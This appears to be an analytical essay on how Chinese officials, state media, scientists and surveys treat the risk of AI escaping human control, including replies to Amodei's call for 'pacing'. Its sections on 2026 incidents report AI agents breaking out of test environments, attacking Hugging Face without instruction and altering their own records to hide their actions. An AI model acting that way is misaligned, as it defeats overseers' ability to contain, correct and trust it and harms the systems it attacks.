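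Some evidence supports the claim that the state can manage the risks. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished its rules. In their own documents, regulators have also named loss of control as a danger. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over framing and priorities.

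The official press also presents governance as something China can offer the world, which can make even caution about AI a source of national pride. In June 2026 state television reported that China was hurrying to set up a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. In August the theory page of People's Daily ran Chen Zhimin's *China's Threefold Path in Leading Global AI Governance* (2026).

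### Chen Yixin's six risks

Chen Yixin's essay appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a CAC magazine. His ministry runs China's main civilian intelligence service. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, calls the essay one of the clearest accounts to date of how China assesses the dangers of AI. Chen named six principal risks, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026).

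Chen put political security first. He wrote that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply and on a large scale, which he called "cognitive warfare". Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution, told reporters that Beijing particularly fears fake videos of senior leaders. His example, reported in Cumhuriyet's *Çin’in istihbarat şefinden yapay zeka uyarısı*, was a realistic clip of Xi saying something he never said.

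Chen also warned that AI makes it easier to find flaws in computer systems and write malicious software. He said foreign spies can use it to gather state data and trade secrets, and that some Chinese users give away sensitive information by typing it into foreign chatbots. He also listed foreign restrictions on technology, outdated laws, and weapons guided by algorithms as risks. His proposed remedies included stronger security reviews, a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, new laws, and more research into Chinese chips and software, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

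Some of Chen's warnings could come from a Western security minister, since deepfakes of leaders and AI-assisted hacking are dangers in any country. But he attributes much of the danger to foreigners, and his remedies mostly give more power to departments like his own. China Daily, Business Standard and Mint, an Indian business newspaper, report no warning from him that an AI system might itself escape human control.

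He also used only American models as examples of danger, naming Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. Yet researchers told Reuters, in the report that CNA carried, that in August 2026 Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute. The essay's readers could reasonably conclude that China needs protection from American AI without considering the risks of Chinese AI.

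The first risk bears most directly on public consent. Suppose thousands of posts appear in a week demanding that a laboratory in Hangzhou stop training larger models. An official who has read Chen's essay may ask whether a foreign intelligence service generated them. The question is reasonable because such operations exist and AI makes them harder to detect. But worried residents could have written all of the posts, and their concerns become easier to dismiss as AI gets better at imitating citizens.

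China Daily's English article on the essay gave foreign readers a less anti-American text than Chinese readers of the magazine got. It repeats the passage on hostile forces but leaves out the names of the American models, referring only to "some countries and organizations" that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. Mint reports that Chen used the American and Israeli war with Iran to show how AI changes combat. China Daily's article mentions changing warfare but not that war. The reporter may have left these details out for lack of space, or an editor may have had the approaching summit between Xi and Donald Trump in mind.

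### The reply to Dario Amodei

On 12 September 2026, the day before Chen's essay came out, Dario Amodei published an appeal to slow AI development. Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. His essay made one claim about AI and several about China, and the Chinese replies treated the AI claim very differently from the claims about China.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons why AI progress may outrun people's ability to control it. The first is that AI now helps build the next generation of AI, so capabilities are growing faster. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

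He proposes "pacing", which he says does not mean halting. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Anthropic has promised to do this regardless of what its rivals decide. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei says that China must not get ahead in AI and that the United States should act to prevent this. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the central passage, where he agrees that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". He believes projects linked to the Communist Party would take risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and might use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. He therefore thinks American companies can slow down only as much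 as their lead allows.

*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to stop chip smuggling and China's remote use of foreign data centres. He also wanted to prevent unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

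Global Times, a nationalist tabloid that belongs to People's Daily, answered on 13 September. China Daily and the foreign ministry followed the next day.

| What Amodei wrote | The Chinese reply |
|---|---|
| AI that helps build AI may outrun human control | No direct answer |
| A stronger swarm of agents could take over the internet | No direct answer |
| Outside evaluators should work inside each company | No direct answer |
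| Companies in democracies should coordinate | China Daily: a club that writes its rules before inviting anyone |
| A Chinese lead would be a grave danger | Foreign ministry: fearmongering and confrontation |
| Washington should restrict chips and distillation | Global Times: a hidden agenda to hold China back |
| Governments should seek a global agreement | Global Times: he wants to strangle China first and negotiate later |

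The table is based on the passages that news agencies and broadcasters quoted, so it may omit a sentence on the other points, but the emphasis is clear enough. The headline phrase was "Cold War playbook". Global Times acknowledged that the essay looked like a "rational statement" about safety, then listed three measures that it said revealed the true purpose: the ban on chips and machinery, the campaign against distillation, and tighter security to stop the theft of model weights. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) gives the list.

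Global Times touched on the danger once, arguing that shutting China out would "significantly increase" the cost of trial and error and the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The newspaper thus accepted that loss of control is possible and used it as an argument for including China. This is a serious argument, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute insists on Chinese participation in its draft treaty for a similar reason. But the argument doesn't help readers judge whether AI development is going too fast.

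China Daily called the support for pacing from Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Its strongest point, as CNA reports, was that a global safety framework without China is "not quite global". Amodei's third and last step does include China in principle, but he doubts how far that is possible.

According to Mint, a reporter asked the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether China's AI industry threatened the United States, and he replied that "threat narratives" would make cooperation harder. If that was the question, he may have been dismissing talk of a Chinese threat without commenting on whether AI is dangerous. Many reports, and the opening of Mint's own article, instead treat his word "fearmongering" as a rejection of warnings about AI. CNA dates the briefing to 14 September, while the Russian site iXBT dates it to 16 September.

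Global Times went further on 16 September in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), which quoted Chinese experts who said that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the aim of containing China. Both sides do want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about how dangerous AI is, and that is the part of the dispute Chinese citizens would need to know about to form their own views.

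### Is the charge of national interest fair?

It has a solid basis in Amodei's own words. He writes that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Four months earlier, Anthropic's policy paper *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership* said that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and warned against making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

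Western critics made similar charges independently. In June, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* used that phrase about an earlier essay of his, three months before Global Times did. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that his proposals would protect Anthropic from smaller competitors. Bauschard thinks democracies do need to keep up with China, but says Amodei does not back up all his claims about a Chinese lead. He also points to a tension between the essay's view that AI might escape everyone's control and its apparent assumption that AI built by China would obey the Chinese government.

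There is also evidence that the United States could slow down without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice as far as now, if they could not follow American work closely. When American companies hold back new models, Chinese laboratories have less to learn from. The article presents this as good news for Americans who want regulation, but a Chinese official could take it as proof that "pacing" would keep China in second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will never agree to a deal that keeps it there permanently.

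The word "hidden" is harder to defend, since Amodei published his requests to Washington in the essay. More importantly, his motives are little evidence of whether he is right about the danger, because a company can profit from fear of a real danger. Chinese regulators also seem to take the problem seriously. On 1 September, before the essay appeared, a senior CAC official urged vigilance against models that break out of test environments and attack outside systems.

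Amodei's claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" these risks should have been challenged, but it wasn't. In his essay, he describes a serious failure at OpenAI and admits to similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic. A critic in Beijing could have cited those incidents to ask why anyone should trust American companies with a lead in AI, which would also have informed Chinese readers about them.

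The editorials also did not respond to Amodei's statement that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. This is close to the second condition in the Statement on Superintelligence. A newspaper that wanted to expose him could have asked which society he meant, since his plan lets companies in democratic countries set limits first. The editorials argued that China as a state deserved a role in decisions about AI, but did not discuss whether the Chinese public should have a say.

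### What Chinese-language readers saw

China Daily's editorial was in English, so it is poor evidence of what the woman in Chengdu saw that day. Global Times is better evidence because it usually publishes its editorials in both English and Chinese. Chen's essay is better still because he wrote it for a domestic magazine.

State media had written about Anthropic before September. On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian (2026), the state broadcaster's WeChat account, published a long article about the company. It opened with Amodei's promises of cured diseases, doubled lifespans and an end to poverty, and acknowledged his company's "astonishing technical capabilities". So state media do not hide who he is or what he hopes AI will do.

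By the time Amodei called for a slowdown, English-language state outlets had already settled on an explanation of his motives that could be applied to each new proposal. In June, Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) attributed the company's May paper to fear of Chinese progress. Later that month, the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two advanced models, and the company withdrew them worldwide. In China Daily, Wang and Zhang's *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI* (2026) compared the order to the Cold War. Global Times used "anxiety" again in its headline of 16 September.

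Some of that account is a response to events. American restrictions on chips are real, and a Chinese journalist who ignored them would leave out something readers need to know. But public understanding suffers when coverage deals only with the restrictions. Readers who are told that Amodei wants to deny China chips, but not why he fears a swarm of agents, can judge his motives without being able to assess his warning.

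### Can this framing change people's minds?

Propaganda may fail because people can recognise, ignore or resent it, so we need experiments to show whether official framing changes people's opinions. None of the following experiments concerned AI.

In *How Government-Controlled Media Shifts Policy Attitudes through Framing* (2022), Jennifer Pan, Zijie Shao and Yiqing Xu showed respondents in China segments of state television news about issues on which the Chinese government had substantially changed its position. The segments framed the issues in line with official policy, and people who watched them moved closer to the government's position, whatever their earlier leanings. The researchers found this shift on both domestic and foreign policy and could still detect it up to 48 hours later.

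The design matters for consent because it tests what happens when a government reverses its position. If the result holds for AI, state media might increase support for building superintelligence this year and for banning it the next. Polls would show strong support both times, even though people had learned only that the government's position had changed.

Daniel Mattingly and Elaine Yao studied more emotional messages in *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* (2022). In a series of experiments, more than 6,800 people in China watched real clips with nationalist themes from television dramas, state-backed social media accounts and news broadcasts. The clips made viewers angrier and more hostile to foreigners, and the hostility lasted for up to a week. The clips had no effect on viewers' opinions of the government's performance or their stated willingness to protest.

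That split suggests that the "Cold War playbook" message might well make Chinese readers suspicious of an American who proposes a slowdown. It seems less likely to make them happier with how their own government handles AI, or to calm those who fear for their jobs. Readers might be much less suspicious of a Chinese scientist who made the same proposal, unless the press linked him to foreigners.

Haifeng Huang found in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018) that heavy-handed propaganda lowered Chinese citizens' opinion of the government but also made them less willing to protest, because it signalled the state's strength. The same effect would complicate a survey on AI, since people could think worse of official policy and still see no point in opposing it.

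All these studies measure average differences between groups over a short time. An average can shift even if most people in the group have not changed their minds. The participants also watched what the researchers gave them, whereas at home they might have changed the channel. On the other hand, a few minutes of video is very little exposure compared with years of similar coverage. *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, studied longer exposure by comparing Chinese students who had used new school textbooks with students who had used the old ones. The new books led to more favourable views of China's system of government and more scepticism about free markets, but the evidence on behaviour was mixed.

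Framing effects tend to weaken when people hear the other side. In a 2004 study of competing frames in the United States, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found that people who heard both sides mostly went back to judging by their own values. So the effect of the Global Times editorial on Chinese readers depends partly on whether they can also find Amodei's argument about AI, or a Chinese scientist's version of it, elsewhere.

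## Which AI risk arguments reach Chinese readers

Chinese readers who have seen only the attacks on Amodei's motives can find his central fear in their own government's documents. In September 2024 TC260, the committee that writes the standards for chatbots, published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in Chinese and English. Its list of AI risks ends with the possibility that AI will acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". TC260 answers to the CAC, the internet regulator, so the list is evidence that the authorities do not simply hide the danger of runaway AI.

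### Loss of control in official documents

TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre issued a second version in September 2025. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, they added the risk that an AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence and then start to gather resources and power. They also adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

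*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes proposals for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and for developers to consider circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

Sheehan and Singer considered whether China published the second version of the framework to impress foreign diplomats, and concluded that it was mainly for domestic readers. Officials launched it during an annual Chinese cybersecurity week, not at the UN General Assembly a week later, and TC260 had already turned parts of the first version into technical standards. But the framework is not binding, and they say that controlling political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules.

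Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in Chinese that the new version of the framework had brought existential risks into policy. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory listed humanity's long-term survival among the framework's aims, China Daily reported. The drafters also want complaint channels and more public awareness of AI safety, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework therefore gives citizens a role in reporting problems.

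In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, published by Geopolitechs, translates one of the risks listed in the policy as "loss of operational control". Users must keep the final say over what an agent does, and agents in sensitive industries may face filing, testing and recalls. A CAC official told reporters that agents' "behavioral loss-of-control" was one of the reasons for the policy, according to a translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China. The agencies call for more public education about the risks of agents. They also want to use agents for "public opinion guidance", so agents could help to shape what the public thinks.

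Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts find talk of catastrophe overstated. They think the American scenarios assume an agent with unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can cap its computing power and spending, restrict its access and switch it off. Two months after the policy came out, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. The experts could reply that OpenAI designed its limits badly, but they can no longer assume that a leading laboratory will design good ones.

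The Party's top leader has since given the same warning. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) said AI must be "always under human control" and called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that this is the first time he is known to have mentioned loss of control specifically about AI. In January he had raised the danger about future technologies in general. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and he did not suggest slowing down.

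This speech reached a much wider audience than a technical framework would. The overseas edition of People's Daily (2026) printed it the next day, though that edition is mainly for Chinese readers abroad. State television also devoted an episode of *Topics in Focus*, a current affairs programme, to the speech. CGAIG's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) summarises the episode's themes as immense opportunities and governance challenges, so it is unclear how much viewers heard about losing control of AI.

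They may also have misunderstood the phrase. Arcesati points out that *kekong*, "controllable", can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A viewer who heard Xi promise "controllable" AI might reasonably think he meant Chinese-made chips. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. The term could mean that a system fails to follow rules or people's wishes, or that people can no longer manage it.

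### Scientists, books and technology accounts

Chinese scientists were writing about the dangers of advanced AI long before officials took up the concern. In 2015 Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, published an article about a "superbrain" that could improve itself and surpass people. He was hopeful but admitted he could not tell whether it would bring angels or devils. In 2021 he and six colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of human-level AI, including systems that escape human control.

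Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* covers Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. Zhou, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety to advance at the same rate as capability. Zhang, of Tsinghua University, said in 2022 that people had expected to lose control of machines only once machines were about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost control of much cruder ones. He wanted the law and "public opinion supervision" to deter deliberate misuse.

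Most of Logogram's sources are in Chinese and appeared on Chinese platforms, and many are speeches to audiences in China. This suggests the scientists are not only trying to reassure foreigners. However, Logogram cautions that experts generally avoid contradicting the Party and have the most freedom where its leaders have not yet settled on a view. Zhang Bo is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security, so he has a commercial reason to stress the risks.

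Some of the scientists have done more than call for research. Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, though he later said the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield. Also in 2023, Andrew Yao and other Chinese academics signed a statement that called AI an "existential risk to humanity" and asked for shutdown procedures. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which Yao, Zhang Yaqin and the policy scholar Xue Lan co-wrote, warned in *Science* of an irreversible loss of human control. Tsinghua put a full Chinese translation of the paper online.

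In 2025 Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, published an article in Chinese about the risk of an AI "Chernobyl accident". The comparison is bold because Soviet secrecy made that disaster worse and Weng's first proposal is transparency. In July 2026 Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University published a Chinese-language report on risk and ethics in the "superintelligence era".

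Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which did much to popularise the argument that a superintelligent machine could destroy humanity, appeared in Chinese in 2015. Translations of Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* followed. Chinese publishers sometimes cut passages from foreign books, so these translations may be incomplete, but removing the main argument from any of the three would leave little of the book.

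### How Chinese media retold AI 2027

Popular technology accounts reach more people than journals do, and they can get a foreign story to Chinese readers within hours. They did so in April 2025, when Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive.

In the scenario, two invented companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, race each other. Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model, and both sides cut corners on safety. In one ending, AI wipes out humanity with a biological weapon. In the other, a small American committee brings its AI under control and makes a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence. The scenario also covers a possible coup against the Communist Party, so it combines a technical warning with material that a Chinese editor would hardly dare to print.

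Researchers then searched Chinese news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs for reactions, and used an AI research tool to look for more. They focused on 4 to 7 April and analysed nine items.

| Item | Known audience | What it did with the Chinese part of the story |
|---|---|---|
| Article on WeChat, Sina Finance and The Paper | Unknown | Left it out of the timeline |
| Zhihu discussion thread | 155,480 views | Argued about it openly |
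| Bilibili video, walkthrough | 105 views | Kept most of the early part, skipped protests against the Chinese government and the whole ending in which the race continues |
| Bilibili video, interview excerpt | 844 views | Ended before the section on the race with China |
| Weibo post | Unknown | Mentioned the race briefly |
| Liu Wei's blog | Unknown | Covered it, calling China "East Big" |
| Juejin post | 24 views | Kept it, under the label of science fiction |
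| Tencent News post | One like, one comment | Left out the rivalry, joked that China had already woken up |
| Yumiok post | Unknown | Left it out |

The first article matters most because it appeared on two mainstream sites. Xin Zhiyuan, a popular technology account, published it less than a day after the scenario came out. Its headline said that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and turn people into NPCs, the background characters in video games.

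The timeline underneath starts with the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 and ends in December 2027, when people have only months left to control their future. It doesn't mention DeepCent, the theft or China. The article quoted critics who found the scenario unscientific, and it reported Kokotajlo's view that AI had a 70% chance of destroying humanity. Readers of The Paper, a Shanghai news site, could therefore learn that a former OpenAI employee expected a catastrophe, but not that he expected Chinese recklessness to contribute to it.

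The thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, was much franker. Users debated whether superintelligence could arrive so soon, how hard it would be to control, and whether American limits on chips made sense. Some dismissed the scenario as half science fiction or as an attempt to influence Washington. One took it more seriously because of Kokotajlo's record as a forecaster. Many objected that the scenario made China the villain. One asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when, by the user's figure, 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants.

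The Zhihu thread had 155,000 views, about 160 times as many as the other three items with view counts combined. The most open discussion therefore had the largest recorded audience, though that audience was very small for a country with over a billion internet users. Zhihu users could discuss the race with China, and many used that freedom to defend their country.

The original website was also accessible in China without a VPN. It is long and in English, and the researchers found only one full Chinese translation, which was credited to Google's Gemini and had 105 views. They suggest that censors may have left the subject alone because few people were interested in it and it was unlikely to mobilise anyone. Both explanations fit what Roberts and King found about other subjects, but neither is enough to predict what the authorities would do if the scenario became widely read.

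Nine items from a few days can't support much more than this. Several said the report was 76 pages long when it has 71, so their writers probably copied from one another, and the nine may reflect only four or five separate decisions about what to leave out. The search could not recover posts that censors had already deleted. It is also impossible to tell from the finished articles whether an official ordered the omissions, an editor was careful, or an author thought Chinese readers would find DeepCent insulting.

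There is also no comparison group. Short summaries leave things out everywhere, and a German blogger's 300-word summary might omit DeepCent too. The interview excerpt on Bilibili may have a similarly ordinary explanation. It covers the first 46 minutes of a three-hour conversation, and the uploader may have stopped there because he was tired. If he cut it deliberately, he removed more than the discussion of China, because the discussion of AI systems with the wrong goals also came later.

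### The Statement on Superintelligence

Nobody seems to have made a similar search of Chinese posts about the Statement, so ordinary users' reactions to it in October 2025 are unknown.

Yao and Zhang Yaqin signed it, which gave it weight in Chinese science. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter also lists Peng Zhang among the company executives who signed. It doesn't give Peng Zhang's employer, but the head of Zhipu, one of China's leading AI companies, has the same name.

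The clearest response in state media is still Zeng Yi's China Daily interview of February 2026. The interviewer worked for People's Daily, so a Chinese version may well exist. Besides advising a slight slowdown, Zeng said that developers now teach models human values by having people rate their answers, and that this method would probably fail with superintelligence. He also said that companies should not weaken safeguards for fear of making a model less capable, and that countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent its reckless development.

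China is one of those countries, but Zeng left readers to draw the conclusion themselves. He named no Chinese company, although Alibaba had publicly embraced superintelligence by the previous October, as CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes.

### Coverage of the 2026 escapes

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had broken out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. Chinese media covered the story heavily, and much of the coverage was about the clean-up.

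Hugging Face had tried to investigate the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, to analyse the logs. According to the South Korean broadcaster SBS (2026), the Chinese edition of Global Times compared the attack to *The Terminator* and said Americans were even more astonished that a Chinese model had helped. The technology site TMTPost published a contributor's article headlined "Zhipu Protected Silicon Valley". STAR Market Daily, a financial newspaper, reported that the Chinese model had cut days of forensic work to hours.

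Chen, Tao and Chen (2026) told Global Times' English readers in *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* that the case showed the value of openness and cooperation. The phrase "rein in", which they took from Reuters, overstates the role of Zhipu's model. The model examined the evidence of an attack, which is useful but doesn't stop an attack.

A reader of any of these articles would learn that AI agents had escaped from their developers and attacked another company, but would also come away thinking that this was something American AI did and Chinese AI helped to fix.

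Later coverage was more thoughtful. On 29 August Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to the science ministry, reported on the investigations by OpenAI and two American research groups. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, the newspaper stressed that nobody had told the agents to attack, and said researchers could no longer avoid asking how to stop agents from making a danger worse by working together. Other Chinese writers asked how Chinese organisations should prepare. OpenAI and the investigators also published their reports in Chinese, so readers who found them could check the newspaper's account against them. According to one investigation, at least a fifth of the agents took an interest in altering their own records to hide what they had done.

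Kimi K3's breach of the British test environment in August is an obvious comparison to the OpenAI case. The Chinese model did not go on to attack a company, so a fair editor would give its breach less space. But an article about how Chinese outlets covered Kimi would reveal more than another about how they covered OpenAI. If they reported the breach plainly and named Kimi's developer, that would be good evidence that Chinese readers can learn about the faults of Chinese models.

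### Five claims about AI risk

The evidence looks very different depending on which claim a writer wants to make.

| Claim | What reaches Chinese readers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI could escape control | It circulates | Both safety frameworks, Xi's speech, scientists' lectures, translated books, news of the OpenAI agents |
| Foreign laboratories are reckless | It circulates, often with a patriotic moral | Global Times on Hugging Face, Chen Yixin's choice of American examples |
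| Chinese laboratories are reckless | Writers often trim it | State reports on emergent misalignment without Qwen, the Xin Zhiyuan timeline without DeepCent |
| China should stop building it | A general or international version circulates | Zeng's advice to slow down, the letters that Huang and Yao signed; no known Chinese-language call for Beijing to stop first |
| Citizens should organise to stop it | No known example | Only indirect: censors' treatment of collective action, chatbots' refusals to help with petitions |

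The third row is less certain than it looks. The Chinese press criticised Baidu after its robotaxis stalled and Xiaomi after a fatal crash, so Chinese technology companies are not generally immune from press criticism. Those failures happened on public roads, where witnesses could record them on their phones. When a model misbehaves inside a laboratory, only employees see it, and newspapers may not report such cases because they never hear of them.

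Whether the argument in the fourth row reaches readers depends largely on who is supposed to stop. A Chinese scientist can sign a letter calling for a worldwide pause, and state media may interview another scientist who sympathises with it. The letter contains no accusation against Beijing, and the pause would apply to Americans as much as to Chinese. An article demanding that China stop while American companies continue would have few supporters in any case, since readers would have to accept second place.

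Chinese controls plausibly restrict talk of blame and action more than talk of the hazard itself. This would explain why the Xin Zhiyuan article kept the loss of human control but dropped DeepCent, and why state media could discuss emergent misalignment without mentioning Qwen. It also fits the older finding that censors care more about crowds than about complaints. But there are few AI examples, and some were chosen because they were striking.

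Another possible explanation is that warnings about loss of control circulate simply because the leadership now agrees with them, in which case they could disappear if it changed its mind. The dates count somewhat against this, since Huang's article and Bostrom's book both came out in China in 2015, nine years before TC260 put loss of control in its framework. The authorities evidently tolerated the idea before they endorsed it, although hardly anyone was paying attention then.

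A researcher could separate the two explanations by looking for warnings that contradict officials' claim that the state can keep AI under control. If articles arguing that no government could control a superintelligence stay online as reliably as Xi's speech does, then the hazard is open to discussion. If censors remove them, then they were allowing other warnings only because those agreed with the official line.

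The part of the hypothesis about blame is also easy to test. One could collect fifty foreign reports that find the same fault in American and Chinese models, then check which models the Chinese versions still name. If Chinese writers dropped GPT-4o as often as Qwen, that part would be wrong. Korean and German versions of the same reports would show how often writers drop names just to shorten the text.

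To measure deletions, researchers could apply the method of King, Pan and Roberts to posts about all five claims. If the hypothesis is right, censors would rarely delete plain warnings, would delete posts attacking Chinese laboratories more often, and would delete calls to organise most often. Similar deletion rates for all five claims would refute the hypothesis, as would heavy deletion of plain warnings or a Chinese petition against superintelligence that gathered thousands of signatures and stayed online.

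Researchers may find no posts to count for the last two claims. If hardly anyone in China posts a call to stop AI, the reason could be fear, an expectation that it would achieve nothing, or a sincere belief that China should carry on. Researchers couldn't tell which from the lack of posts alone.

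## What surveys of Chinese opinion on AI can show

People who never post a call to stop AI might still tell a pollster that they want it stopped. Polling companies and researchers have often asked people in China about AI, and nearly all found strong enthusiasm. But the largest surveys are about AI products and everyday uses. Only a few small ones mention a pause, human extinction or machines that surpass people, and there seems to be no published survey in which a cross-section of the Chinese public was asked about superintelligence.

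### What the large surveys asked

In March and April 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks". Overall, 59% agreed, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford University's AI institute, Stanford HAI. An essay in the magazine Asterisk reports that more than 85% agreed in China, compared with fewer than 45% in the United States. Stanford HAI warns that Ipsos may not include the Chinese figures in its own published reports, which would make them harder to check.

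Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each. The interviews ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The consultancy KPMG helped pay for the study, but the university's researchers ran it. In a separate summary for China, the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025) report that 92% of Chinese respondents accept or approve of AI and 68% are willing to trust it. Only 10% think its risks outweigh its benefits.

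Of the same Chinese respondents, 67% were concerned about negative outcomes from AI, and 51% had seen or suffered some. But 69% thought current safeguards were sufficient, while across all 47 countries only 43% considered the laws adequate. Only 49% of the Chinese respondents knew of any AI rules or policies in their country, so at least 20% called the safeguards sufficient without knowing of any such rules or policies.

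In the same survey, 58% worried that AI would manipulate elections. China has no competitive national elections, so these respondents may have been thinking of other countries or simply agreeing with a statement that sounded alarming. The questionnaire was written for use in 47 countries, so some of its questions will mean little in particular countries.

The public relations company Edelman (2025) asked people in five countries how they felt about "the growing use of AI", on a five-point scale from rejecting it to embracing it. In China 54% embraced it and 10% rejected it, compared with 17% and 49% in the United States. The same poll found that 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, up nine points in two years, according to Telum Media. The American figure was 32%.

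The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation known for careful sampling, did not include China in its 2025 survey of 25 countries, so the results show little about Chinese opinion on AI. The survey asked people whether they trusted China to regulate AI effectively, and a median of 27% across the countries said they did.

Like support for the AI Plus programme, enthusiasm in these surveys doesn't show whether people want superintelligence.

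*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) asked people in nine countries about AI in warfare, using a scale from 1 to 7. Chinese respondents agreed fairly strongly that machines must never decide over life and death without human control, with an average of 5.49. But when asked how appropriate it would be for an AI defence system to destroy enemy units without human intervention, they gave an average of 4.98, well above the midpoint. They may have thought of the units as equipment. Or some of them may tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which would inflate the results of any survey that asks people to agree with positive statements.

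### Questions about a pause and extinction

The first Chinese survey on stopping AI came within a week of the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports 566 people's answers to an online questionnaire. China Daily later interviewed Zeng Yi, one of the paper's four authors, about superintelligence.

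About 27% supported the pause and another 6% wanted one on all large models, for a total of 33% in favour, with 31% against. A further 30% said a pause would not be effective. Many polls don't offer that option. Without it, those people would have had to pick a side or say they were unsure, and the poll could have ended with a majority for or against a pause from the same respondents. Some supporters said they feared a loss of control, the enslavement of humanity or the destruction of the world.

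The respondents were not typical, since 92% already knew about large AI models and many worked on them. Support for compulsory ethics and safety rules was much higher, at 91%, and was high even among people who opposed the pause.

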